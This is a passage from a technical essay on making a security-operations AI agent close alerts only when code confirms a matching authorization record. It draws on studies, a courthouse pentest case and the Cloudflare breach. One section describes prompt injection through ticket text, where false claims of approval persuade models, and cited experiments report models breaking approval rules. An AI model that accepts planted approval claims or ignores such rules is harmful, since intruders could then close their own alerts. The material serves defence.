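| Contradicted | A ban, a rejected request or a denial from someone entitled to give it rules the activity out | An analyst receives the alert at once |
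| Unresolved | The agent has neither found authorization nor ruled it out | The software sends a question to the system's owner and starts a deadline |

A ticket that fails to match does not contradict anything. Even a finding of "contradicted" does not establish an attack, because the owner may have forgotten a conversation, or Lee may have broken the rules with good intentions.

Other systems also let an agent leave a case undecided. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) gives its model four possible verdicts, including "uncertain" and "requires further investigation". The latter triggers a second and final pass through the investigation loop. Here, an unresolved alert stays open, unlike an "Undetermined" one in CORTEX, and a named person is accountable for it.

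The agent questions the machine's owner, as listed in the asset inventory, or a deputy if the owner's own account did the work. It takes the contact details from the staff directory and asks: "Did you approve the installation of this tool on DB-07 by Lee's account at 02:14, and when?" The deadline for a reply depends on the possible damage. It might be fifteen minutes for a critical server at night, with the question going to a duty manager, and four hours for a test machine. If nobody replies in time, an analyst takes over. Similarly, according to SiliconANGLE (2017), Dropbox's bot for questioning staff moved an incident to the top of the security team's list if the employee did not complete the verification.

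An analyst may still close an unresolved alert on other evidence, such as fault logs that confirm Lee's account. The case then needs its own label, for example "harmless, no authorization found". Otherwise, an agent that later consults past cases could mistake the analyst's judgment for an approval.

### Three alerts, step by step

In the first alert, Lee again has a ticket to upgrade the database agent on DB-07 between 01:00 and 03:00. In the second, Lee's colleague Sam creates an administrator account for a new employee. In the third, the database on another server, DB-11, fails at 03:05, and Sam, who is on call, restarts it.

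| Step | Remote-support tool on DB-07 | New administrator account | Restart on DB-11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Lee's account, 02:14 | Sam's account, 10:20 | Sam's account, 03:12 |
| Authorization needed | Specific | Specific | Standing |
| Record cited | The upgrade ticket | A ticket naming the new account and its group | The emergency-repair rule |
| Actor, target, time, approval | All true | All true | All true |
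| Action | Not covered | On the ticket's list | Covered |
| Conditions | None | None | Manager's report not yet filed |
| First outcome | Unresolved | Authorized | Unresolved |

For the installation, the agent cites the upgrade ticket because it is the only one for Lee and DB-07 that night. As before, everything matches except the action. The duty manager receives the question at 02:16. If the reply is "no", the alert is marked contradicted, and an analyst can disconnect the tool after any intruder has had a few minutes instead of a night. If the manager agreed to the installation by phone at 02:00, they enter that approval in the ticketing system under their own login. The agent then cites the new entry, and the gate runs again. The entry records both the time of the call (02:00) and the time the approval was entered (02:20). The company has to decide in advance whether approvals by phone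 count.

The software can check every condition for the new account by comparing fields, so it closes the alert in seconds without using a model to assess scope. CORTEX doesn't take approvals into account, so it would send the alert to a person.

**The restart.** At 03:15 the duty manager, busy with the outage, has not filed the report that the emergency-repair rule requires within 15 minutes. Because the manager misses the deadline, an analyst checks the page, the database's error log and Sam's protected confirmation, and sees no reason to interfere. The alert stays open at low priority until 09:00, when the manager files the report and the gate closes the alert. The emergency rule would not have covered Sam installing a remote-support tool during the repair, because the policy table puts that action in a different row.

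### Instructions compared with enforcement

A simpler approach would add one sentence to the agent's prompt: "Do not close an alert about administrative work unless you have found an approval." *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models obey rules of this kind. Two models drafted response plans for 200 closed incidents from a financial-sector SOC. They could choose from five actions, two of which, isolating a machine and restoring one, needed approval. Each model drafted one plan per incident with the rules in its prompt and one without them, for a total of 800 plans.

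| Model | Plans that broke a rule, rules left out | Plans that broke a rule, rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 87% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 47% |

The same text made one model slightly better and the other far worse. Barbieri and colleagues did not establish why. Three repetitions of the experiment produced nearly the same figure of 87%, so the result was not a fluke of one run.

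Barbieri and colleagues then passed every plan through a checker made of ordinary code. It searched the incident's file for approval evidence and deleted any restricted action that had none, treating both models' plans the same way. It removed 466 actions, 431 of them restorations. They had considered using a second model as the judge, but decided its verdicts would vary between runs and be hard to audit.

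Two other findings are weaker than they look. The plans lost none of the steps that human analysts had taken, but the analysts had taken none of the 466 deleted actions in those incidents, so the deletions could not have removed any of their steps. The analysts' own plans broke no rules, but the approvals for those plans came from a table that translated recorded tasks into actions, not from approval logs. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people had permission where models lacked it.

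Prompts work much better in some settings. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, with requests designed to make it break a company's rules while using tools it was allowed to use. Without the rules in its prompt, it broke them in over 98% of cases. With them, it did so in 13% to 15%, but it also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. A separate model trained to check each action let through about 8%. A SOC should therefore put the rule in the prompt as well, because an agent that knows what the gate requires will look for it. But if a model wrongly closed 13% of unapproved alerts, the prompt alone would be a poor last defence. Shang and colleagues note that code can check a rule directly when the rule and the necessary facts are machine-readable.

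A gate on an agent's verdicts cannot make up for a bad investigation. HESP's gate accepts a verdict only if the claimed cause has a probability of at least 0.8 and the model cites a current observation that supports it. In simulated alerts about a web service, two larger models working alone mislabeled as harmless 25% and 37% of the incidents that needed action. A running list of possible causes, updated after each lookup, cut those figures to 4% and 2% before Liu and Wang added any gate. Adding the gate changed the share of correctly completed cases by at most six percentage points. The gate is also less strict than requiring the activity to match an authorization record, because a ticket only has to make "authorized scan" the likely cause.

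#### A system that runs code first

Zane's thesis shows how the enforced part can run before any model. WARDEN first uses rules written by analysts to compare an alert with a list of known false positives. It closes the alert if the match is strong, sends it to a small model for a second check if the match is weak, and otherwise starts a full investigation. Another model reviews severe or doubtful cases.

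Analysts submitted 60 real alerts in May and June 2026. Code closed nine of them, or 15%, in about 0.1 seconds each. The full investigations took a little over three minutes on average, or about five with the extra review. Of the 60 alerts, WARDEN classified 20 as false positives and eight as real threats, and left 32 for a person. The analysts approved of 54 results, including all nine automatic closures. They chose which alerts to submit, so the share that code could close might be different in an ordinary queue.

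WARDEN's list contains past judgments, not authorizations. Zane acknowledges that WARDEN's rules ignore context such as the day of the week, so a process that is harmless on a workday would also pass at the weekend. The order of work still suits authorization records, with code looking for a full match first and the model investigating only the alerts that have none.

In one case WARDEN investigated, an outside administrator's account removed 13 accounts from the most powerful group on a customer's network within two seconds. Most of the removed accounts belonged to people who had left, and the administrator often did such work. WARDEN left the alert open with a confidence score of 45 out of 100 and rightly advised the analyst to check for a change ticket before closing it. But WARDEN had no tool for looking up tickets, and its closure rule did not require one. It lowers the score for activity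 that fits business hours, and it would have classified the same alert as a false positive if the score had fallen below 30.

Together, these studies support putting the decision in code, but none measures how often a gate stops an agent from closing alerts on unapproved administrative work. SOCpilot concerns response plans, *AgentPolicyForge* concerns requests to business software, and HESP's alerts are simulated.

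### How much work the gate creates

The time this requirement adds depends on how much harmless work has a record. Suppose 1,000 alerts all need authorization, 10 of them are attacks and, as before, 2% of attacks have a matching record. The hours are based on 13 minutes for each alert left open, the average in the small timing test by Banstola and colleagues.

| Harmless work with a matching record | Alerts closed | Alerts left open | Share of open alerts that are attacks | Analyst hours |
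|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495 | 505 | 1.9% | 109 |
| 80% | 792 | 208 | 4.7% | 45 |
| 95% | 941 | 59 | 16.5% | 13 |

The 80% row is the earlier worked example, and its 208 open alerts take 45 hours. Going from 80% to 95% removes nearly three-quarters of that work, and an analyst then finds an attack in about one alert in six instead of one in 21.

Coverage affects safety as well as analysts' workload. The gate closes the same 0.2 attacks in every row, but analysts have limited time and may not reach all the alerts it leaves open. A team with 45 hours could review every open alert at 80% coverage. At 50%, it could review only 208 of the 505 open alerts, and if it picked them at random, it would miss nearly six of the ten attacks.

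Asking owners to confirm work that lacks a record shifts some of the load from analysts to owners. If owners confirm 70% of the harmless work and wrongly confirm 5% of attacks, then at 80% coverage the analysts' share falls from 208 alerts to 69, or about 15 hours. But owners have 208 questions to answer, and the number of attacks that the process wrongly closes rises from 0.2 to about 0.7 in every 1,000 alerts. An owner who receives ten questions a night will soon approve them without reading, which would push the error rate above 5%.

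### The objection from poor records

Many organizations' records are closer to the 50% row than the 95% row, and some are worse. Critics can fairly object that the gate would overwhelm their analysts. Zane rejected a related idea on these grounds. Zane's employer monitors hundreds of customers' networks but does not administer them, and Zane argued that asking every customer to report each maintenance job would be unsustainable.

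Staff would also adapt to the gate. If an unmatched job brings a phone call at 02:16, an administrator has a strong reason to file a broad ticket such as "maintenance, all database servers, all weekend". If such tickets raised coverage from 50% to 95% but also matched 20% of attacks, open alerts would fall from 505 to about 58, and the number of attacks wrongly closed would rise from 0.2 to 2. A manager who tracked only the length of the queue would consider the gate a success despite the additional missed attacks.

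The policy table is the first defence against overload. It applies the strict requirement only to actions that would do the most damage, and lets standing entries, which an owner writes once, cover routine sessions. A careful intruder will therefore prefer the routine sessions, and the SOC has to accept that risk or make those rows stricter later.

A SOC can also begin with two or three kinds of activity. If remote-support tools and new administrator accounts made up 100 of the 1,000 alerts, with the same share of attacks, the gate would leave about 51 open even at 50% coverage, or 11 hours of work. For the first month, the software can record what it would have done without closing or blocking anything. This takes little effort and replaces the guesses in the table with the organization's own figures. An outside provider could start with customers that already keep tickets and will grant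 read-only access to them, so nobody has to report the same job twice.

The most useful reply is to treat harmless work without a record as a fault in the records, then count and repair those faults. Each time an unresolved alert turns out to be harmless, the analyst notes whether the ticket was missing or late, the server name was wrong, or the scope was too vague to judge. These faults tend to repeat. Zane observes that the same backup job, monitoring script or scanner may set off the same alert on the same machine every day. If 300 of the 495 unmatched harmless alerts came from one nightly script, a single standing authorization would raise coverage from 50% to 80%.

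Counting only faults would encourage vague tickets, so the SOC should also track how many people, machines and hours each ticket covers. The scope check should return "unclear" when a ticket says only "maintenance". An administrator who files such a ticket then still gets a phone call, which they could have avoided by taking a minute to name the program.

These replies are convincing for an organization that has a change process but follows it unevenly. Where administrators keep almost no records, the gate would take a lot of effort to reveal only that the records are missing, and analysts would do better to test innocent explanations until the records improve.

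### Testing the agent

Ordinary accuracy tests can miss an agent's most important fault, which is reaching a verdict without using the authorization records. Pairs of alerts expose this fault when both alerts have identical logs but only one has a ticket that covers the event. The agent passes a pair only if it gets both alerts right. An agent that closes every alert, or one that closes none, scores 50% on the individual alerts but passes no pairs.

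Shang and colleagues built their benchmark on a similar principle. Every violation in it uses a tool that the rules permit, so a checker has to look at the details of the request. Half the cases comply and half do not, and the rules include time windows, backdated entries and approval by two people. Code checked each label and a person reviewed it. A test set for authorization could follow the same method, starting from a ticket that fully covers Lee's installation and changing one thing at a time:

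| Change to the records | Correct outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Authorized |
| Remove the ticket | Unresolved |
| Make the ticket search time out, or return nothing for any query | Unresolved, with a fault report |
| Assign the ticket to Sam | Unresolved |
| Change the server to DB-08 | Unresolved |
| End the window at 02:00 | Unresolved |
| Date the approval 02:30 | Unresolved |
| Change the work to an upgrade of the database agent | Unresolved |
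| Split the details between two tickets, one for Lee and one for DB-07 | Unresolved |
| Replace the description with "maintenance" | Unresolved |
| Add the owner's refusal | Contradicted |

Some tests should keep the right ticket but make it hard to find, for example by listing DB-07 under its older name, so that an agent can't do well by giving up early. Other tests should include a persuasive claim of approval in the command line but no record that supports it.

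Most of these cases test code, so engineers can run them as ordinary software tests after every update. Testing the model's judgment of scope takes more cases. If the model wrongly accepts none of 300 near-miss descriptions, its true error rate on similar descriptions is probably below 1%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of trials. With only 30 descriptions, the same result would rule out only rates above about 10%. The team should repeat this test whenever it changes the model, since SOCpilot's two models reacted in opposite ways to the same text.

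The team should also run the whole set three times: with no authorization rule, with the rule in the prompt, and with the gate. The difference between the second and third runs shows how many wrong closures the gate prevents. The number of covered alerts that stay open shows how much unnecessary work it adds.

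## Whether the authorization record can be trusted

In the earlier worked example, a matching record divided the odds of an attack by 40, but only because 2% of attacks had one. An intruder who can write approvals can close their own alerts, and the gate will help them do it. A record therefore deserves weight only if the person under investigation could not have produced it. Four properties make that likely:

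- independence, meaning that the person who acted did not also give the approval;
- authority, meaning that the approver was entitled to permit this action on this system;
- integrity, meaning that nobody altered the record after the approval;
- precedence, meaning that the record existed before the act.

Suppose a ticket permits Lee to install the remote-support tool on DB-07, and Lee's own account approved it. The approval is not independent, and neither is any approval logged like LEGION's "approved_by: self". Code can catch this by comparing the requester's name with the approver's, but the comparison will pass if an intruder controls both Lee's account and a second account called "J. Novak", and uses the second to approve Lee's request. The check should therefore look up both accounts in the personnel system and refuse approvals from accounts that belong to no current employee.

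A ticket that Lee files at 02:30 fails on precedence because it came after the 02:14 installation, however well it describes it. The duty manager's phone approval is a less serious problem, because the manager agreed before the installation and only the record came later. A SOC can accept such an entry, but it then relies entirely on the manager's independence and authority.

### Authority: the Iowa courthouse arrests

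Just after midnight on 11 September 2019, two security testers entered the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel, Iowa, set off the alarm and waited for the police. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire, a company the Iowa Judicial Branch had hired to test its security. They carried a letter of authorization signed by three employees of the state court administrator's office.

DeMercurio and Wynn (2026) give their side of what followed in *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, citing police video and sworn testimony. A sergeant phoned one of the signatories, who confirmed that the letter covered the situation, and at 00:54 a deputy told the two men they could leave. Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived about two minutes later. He objected that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the courts, and ordered the two men arrested. They spent about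 20 hours in jail on burglary charges. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass, then dropped them on 30 January 2020.

The letter did well on three of the four properties. The testers had not signed it, they had it with them when the deputies arrived, and the sheriff did not object that anyone had altered it. The sheriff's objection was about whether the office that issued the letter had the power to authorize the work. The sergeant could not resolve that by phone, because a signatory can confirm signing a letter but not that their office had the power to grant what it says.

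Control of the building was divided. The county owned it and provided the court with space, and the sheriff was in charge of security. But court staff worked in the building, a judge chaired its security committee, and the sheriff was carrying out a security order that a judge had issued in 2008. An outside law firm that investigated for the judiciary concluded that the courts appeared to have authority over security in the areas they oversee, such as courtrooms, but that their authority over the rest of a courthouse was unclear (Associated Press, 2019).

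Later proceedings did not settle who could authorize entry to the courthouse. *Lawsuit over 'authorized' courthouse burglary bounces back to state court* (Kauffman, 2023) reports that a federal judge was inclined to agree that the judiciary could control access to courthouses, but found it unclear how far it could do so without other officials, such as the sheriff. The judge dismissed the testers' constitutional claim and returned the rest of the case to state court. In January 2026 the county and the sheriff agreed to pay the testers $600,000. The terms, as the testers' lawyer sets them out in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), exchange money for the end of the lawsuit and do not cover who could authorize entry. The testers nevertheless regard the settlement as confirmation that their work was authorized.

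Even the organization that gave the permission disputed its scope. SC Media's *Burglary charges dropped against Coalfire pen testers* quotes the Judicial Branch as saying it "did not intend, or anticipate" forced entry into a building. Accounts of the phone calls that night also conflict. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2020), one contact named in the letter did not answer, and another did not believe the men had permission for physical intrusions.

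The same client's permission caused no trouble at the judiciary's own building in Des Moines, where a state trooper came across the testers, verified their authorization and let them continue, according to *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026). Authority depends on both the approver and the target, so someone entitled to permit an action on one system may not be entitled to permit it on another.

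Teams within a company may also share a system. The head of the database team may own the data on DB-07 while an infrastructure team owns the machine, and each may think its own approval is enough. An agent needs a list, agreed in advance by both teams, of who may approve which actions on which systems and where both must agree, because job titles don't settle this. If the list doesn't cover the case, the verdict on the alert is "unresolved". This verdict doesn't accuse anyone, since an analyst can infer very little about a person's intentions from a flaw in the authority of whoever gave the approval they relied on.

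Secrecy made the Iowa dispute more likely. The judiciary had asked that local law enforcement not be told about the test beforehand, so the one party likely to object never saw the plan. Coalfire's chief executive told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had not realized the state owned some things and the county owned others. The chief justice later barred testers from breaking in or entering after hours, and required court administrators to consult local officials and have a lawyer review contracts. A company that hides a test from its SOC runs a similar risk. It can reduce that risk by getting every owner of the affected systems to agree to the authorization, then filing it with someone outside the SOC, such as a duty manager.

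### Integrity: intruders in the ticketing system

In November 2023 an intruder used stolen credentials to enter the internet company Cloudflare's ticketing system, Jira. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) traces the credentials to a breach the month before at Okta, which supplied Cloudflare's login system. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of exposed credentials but missed four, which staff wrongly believed were unused. One belonged to a service account (a login for software rather than a person) that had administrator rights over Jira.

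The intruder read 36 of roughly two million tickets, some about Cloudflare's response to the Okta breach, and created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's. Prince and colleagues report no forged or altered tickets. They call the system a bug database, so it may not have held any approvals.

In a company that did keep its change approvals there, an intruder with the same access could have undermined all four properties:

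| Property | What control of the ticketing system puts in doubt |
|---|---|
| Independence | The invented employee may have approved the intruder's request |
| Authority | The intruder may have added that employee to the list of approvers |
| Integrity | Someone may have widened the approved work after the approval |
| Precedence | The dates come from a server that the intruder controls |

An alert about an administrative action exposed the intruder at Cloudflare. At 15:58 on 23 November the intruder added the service account to an administrator group. Two minutes later an automated alert reached the security team, which disabled the account at 16:35. A careful SOC would require a ticket for this kind of change, but the intruder could write to Jira, so an agent that searched there for a ticket could have found one the intruder had created.

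The intruder had been in Jira for eight days by then. A SOC that discovers such an intrusion has to treat its record-based verdicts from that period as unresolved. If it had closed 100 alerts a day by matching them to tickets, it would have 800 to reopen, which would take about 173 hours at the 13 minutes per alert used earlier. If the gate stored each ticket as it stood at closure, code can compare these copies with backups from before the intrusion and find approvals that someone edited in between. But a ticket forged during those eight days has no earlier version to compare, so an analyst has to ask the supposed approver.

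That conversation may not be private either. The FBI and CISA advisory *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated by US and allied agencies in July 2025) describes a criminal group that searches its victims' Slack, Microsoft Teams and email for discussion of the intrusion. Members often join the calls where staff plan their response, sometimes under new identities they create inside the organization and back up with fake social media profiles. The group also persuades helpdesks to reset an employee's password and move the second login factor to a device the group controls.

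Against such a group, an agent that asks DB-07's owner about the installation over chat may alert the intruder, and a "yes" from the owner's account may come from the intruder. A second factor adds little if the helpdesk recently moved it to a new device, because the intruder may have requested the change. Once a SOC suspects that intruders can read its messages, an analyst should phone the owner on a number the company recorded well before the event, and discuss the case on a system that can't be accessed with the ordinary company login.

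### Why ticket text is untrusted input

A person without special access can also influence a verdict through what they write in a ticket. A language model receives its instructions and the ticket as one run of text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the text it should only evaluate. Requesters and commenters can add text to a ticket, and strangers can too if the company turns incoming email into tickets.

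Canale's 2026 tests, described earlier, are an example of this danger. The planted text that worked was mostly false claims of approval. A filter that looks for commands to the model would miss these claims, and blocking every claim of approval would also block the many honest tickets that say someone has approved the work. Canale planted the text in alerts, not tickets. It might well be more persuasive in a ticket, because a model checking authorization is instructed to look there for approvals.

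Warning the model gives only partial protection. When a note marked the claim as unverified, the small model in Hu's experiment still approved 9% of risky actions. At that rate, an attacker who made a dozen independent attempts would expect about one to succeed.

Structured fields are safer because code only compares them. If the server field accepts only names from the asset inventory, it rejects persuasive text as an invalid name. The approver field should hold an account identifier that the ticketing system writes when someone presses the approval button. The sentence "the head of the database team has approved this" in the description then has no effect on the approval check, whether or not it is true.

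The model still has to read prose when a ticket describes the work in sentences. The gate proposed earlier leaves the model to judge only scope, so hostile text can at most cause a wrong judgment about scope, on a ticket that somebody approved for that person and machine. Showing the model only the approved version also excludes later comments and ensures that the approver had a chance to notice anything odd in the text.

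Free text can make an authorization record contradictory even when nobody is hostile. DeMercurio and Wynn recount that one section of Coalfire's rules gave the testing hours as 06:00 to 18:00 Mountain time, although Iowa is in the Central zone, while another allowed physical tests "during the day and evening". The sheriff cited the 06:00 to 18:00 limit in a press interview and did not know about the other section until the reporter pointed it out. A form with one start time and one end time would have made the parties choose. But structured fields do not make a record true, because an intruder who can approve tickets can pick DB-07 from a menu as easily as an administrator can.

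### Defences and their limits

Separation of duties, such as ING's rule of two independent reviewers, prevents anyone from both requesting and approving the same work, so an intruder who has only Lee's password can't do both. The rule is hard to keep at 02:14, when only one engineer may be awake, and an overloaded approver may approve requests without reading them. It also depends on who can create accounts, since Cloudflare's intruder was able to create one for a colleague who didn't exist.

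A related defence is to limit what the accounts being checked can write to the authorization record. Lee must be able to file a ticket, but only accounts in a separate approvers' group should be able to mark it approved, and Lee should not be able to change that group. The list of accounts with write access must include those used by connected software, because the account that gave Cloudflare's intruder control of Jira belonged to an outside application. The ticketing system administrator's activity also raises alerts, and the SOC needs to check those against a record kept elsewhere, for example by the finance or audit department.

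Signed approvals protect a record even if an intruder controls the system that stores it. The approver's device holds a secret key and uses it to compute a signature from the exact text of the ticket. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing one character of the ticket makes the check fail. A valid signature shows that someone used the key on that text, but not that the approver read it or had authority over DB-07. Anyone who steals the key can sign whatever they like. Malicious content can also carry a valid signature, as the 3CX updates carried the company's.

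An append-only log protects the order and completeness of approvals. Software gives each entry a seal, a short code computed from the entry and the seal before it:

```
seal[n] = hash(seal[n-1] + entry[n])
```

A hash function turns any text into a short code that changes unpredictably when the text changes. Each log entry has a seal, which is a hash of the entry and the previous seal. If an intruder edits entry 50, seal 50 no longer matches it. Recomputing that seal breaks seal 51, and so on to the end of the log. An intruder who controls the whole server could recompute every seal, so another system has to save a copy of the latest seal, say every hour. Even then, the seals can only show that nobody rewrote an entry later, not that it was true when it was logged.

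The remaining defence is to require two records that different people keep in different systems, such as the change ticket and a log of approvals held by the approver's department. Its value depends on how separate the records are. The first row below uses the figures from the earlier worked example. The others assume, for illustration, that 95% of harmless work with a ticket also appears in the approval log, and that an intruder who has obtained a matching ticket can get into a separately protected log 5% of the time.

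| Records required | Harmless alerts that match | Attacks that match | Odds of an attack divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 80% | 2% | 40 |
| Ticket and a separately protected log | 76% | 0.1% | 760 |
| Ticket and a log that the same login opens | 76% | 2% | 38 |

If the two systems are truly separate, the second record makes a match 19 times stronger. If one stolen login opens both, the second record adds no protection against the intruder, and the SOC does slightly worse than with the ticket alone because legitimate work missing from the log leaves more harmless alerts open. Many companies use a single login for almost everything, so they should check whether it would open both systems before paying for a second one. A log that automatically copies its entries from the ticketing system is no better, because it will copy a forged approval too.

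### Valid approvals for harmful work

Suppose Lee and the head of the database team agree to steal customer records together. Lee files a ticket to copy the database to an outside server as a migration test, and the head signs it the afternoon before the copy. The approver is not Lee, has authority over DB-07, and gave approval before the work began. Nobody alters the ticket, and it matches the approval log. Every check passes because the checks can establish that two people took part, but not that those people have different interests.

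Choosing the approver at random makes collusion harder. If ten people may approve work on DB-07 and software picks one at random for each request, Lee's accomplice gets it one time in ten. Lee could withdraw and refile the request, and three attempts would raise the chance to 27%, so the software should assign a refiled request to the same approver. This method requires ten people who understand the database well enough to judge the request, and a small company is unlikely to have them.

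It does not address an insider who acts alone under an approval given in good faith, as in the earlier example where Lee passed off copying as a backup test. The ticket is valid, so an analyst would have to notice what happened to the data afterwards. If the copied records later leave the destination server for a private storage account, that transfer is a new event and needs its own authorization.
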